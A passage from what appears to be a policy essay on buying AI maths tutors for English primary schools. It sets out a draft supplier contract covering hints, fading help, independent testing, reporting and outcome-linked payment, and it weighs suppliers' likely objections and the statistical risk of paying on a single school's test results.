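Goblins also shows that rules can conflict with what appeals to pupils. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects that pupils liked talking to a cartoon of their own teacher. Under England's rules, suppliers should avoid characters that give an impression of personhood, except in short tasks such as role play. A supplier that relies on such a character to bring pupils back should expect English schools to ask for another way of doing so.

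### A one-page specification

The draft contract below covers 100 ten-year-olds who will study fractions and angles. The numbers are starting points, and a lawyer would need to add the usual terms.

1. **Skills.** Pupils will add and subtract fractions with denominators up to 12, and find missing angles in triangles, without the tutor. They may keep a multiplication chart. Only the school can change this list.
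2. **Test.** Three weeks after the last lesson on each topic, the school tests every pupil on paper, without AI. The school writes the problems and does not show them to the supplier. The marker does not know who had the tutor.
3. **Help within a problem.** The tutor gives a hint first and more help after each attempt that addresses the step. After three failed hints, it settles that one step and moves on. A teacher can switch on worked examples for pupils who are new to a skill.
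4. **Fading.** For each skill, the tutor lowers its help by one level after two successes in a row and raises it by one level after a failure. It keeps the level from one session to the next, and it opens each week with a problem without help. If a pupil has needed the strongest help for three weeks, it tells her teacher.
5. **Settings.** Tutoring is the starting mode, and only a teacher can turn it off. The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, and first shows the school how the new one handles 50 agreed conversations.
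6. **Reports.** Every half-term, the supplier lists for each pupil and skill the strongest help she needed, the problems she solved without help, her requests for the tutor to do the work, and how many of those it granted. It reports minutes separately.
7. **Payment.** The school pays £16 a pupil in three instalments, however much she uses the tutor. It pays up to £4 more in proportion to the gain over the comparison group, with the full £4 at 0.2 standard deviations. Nothing depends on minutes, visits, messages or ratings.
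8. **The school's part.** The school provides three supervised sessions a week and runs the comparison that the test needs.

Clause 4 adds a rule that applies beyond a single problem, which the standards lack. To follow it, the tutor has to remember each pupil's level. The Department for Education allows a product to remember what learners enter if it is directly relevant to supporting their learning. In the same guidance, the department asks suppliers to report how long each pupil uses the product, so clause 6 still includes minutes of use.

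Clause 5 is included because a tutor can change during a contract. Since the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy has redesigned its program to work Khanmigo into the lessons, according to Chalkbeat's *AI can help students learn new material*. The redesign may well be an improvement, but the trial's results no longer describe the program a school would get.

### What the supplier will object to

The school's test plan costs money because it means three papers for each of 100 pupils, which take 20 hours to mark at four minutes each. A small supplier cannot absorb that cost for every customer, and it shouldn't have to, because the school needs the results anyway to decide whom to help next. Several schools could share one set of problems. Large tests are also feasible. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a randomised experiment in Hamilton County, Tennessee, tested more than 6,000 middle-school pupils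 one week after they had practised, on both practised and unpractised material. The project had more help than a school can count on, but the pupils needed no special equipment to take part.

The supplier will also point out that it has salaries to pay now, while the results come later. Under the draft, though, 80 per cent of the maximum payment doesn't depend on results, and the first test takes place six weeks after a three-week topic begins. However, if the losses that researchers estimated among Chinese pupils really took two years to appear, a one-year contract would miss them, so the school should repeat the test before each renewal.

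The supplier's best objection is that pupils' results may not be due to the tutor, since pupils also have teachers, parents and other chatbots. Random assignment accounts for most of these influences, but it doesn't help if pupils never open the tutor. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports that nearly half of the elementary pupils who had to use an AI platform on their own never did, although the school had set time aside. The supplier is therefore right to want an adult in the room, and clause 8 provides for one. If the school cancels the sessions, it should still pay the £4.

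Even a fair comparison can mislead by chance. In the school's test plan, with 100 pupils and a correlation of 0.6 between the two topics, the estimated gain has a standard error of √(2(1 − 0.6)/100), or about 0.09 standard deviations. Suppose the school paid the whole £4 if the estimate was above 0.1 and nothing otherwise. It would pay 13 per cent of the time for a tutor that taught pupils nothing extra, and would pay nothing 13 per cent of the time for one with a true gain of 0.2. If three such schools pooled their results, both risks would fall to about 3 per cent.

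The sliding payment in clause 7 makes bad luck less costly but doesn't remove it. In a single school, the supplier would receive on average about 70p a pupil for the useless tutor and about £3.30 for the good one. A supplier that knows its product works should accept those odds, and might ask for a larger share of the fee to depend on the test. The school should hesitate before agreeing, because tying more money to ten fraction problems makes it more tempting to teach only those.
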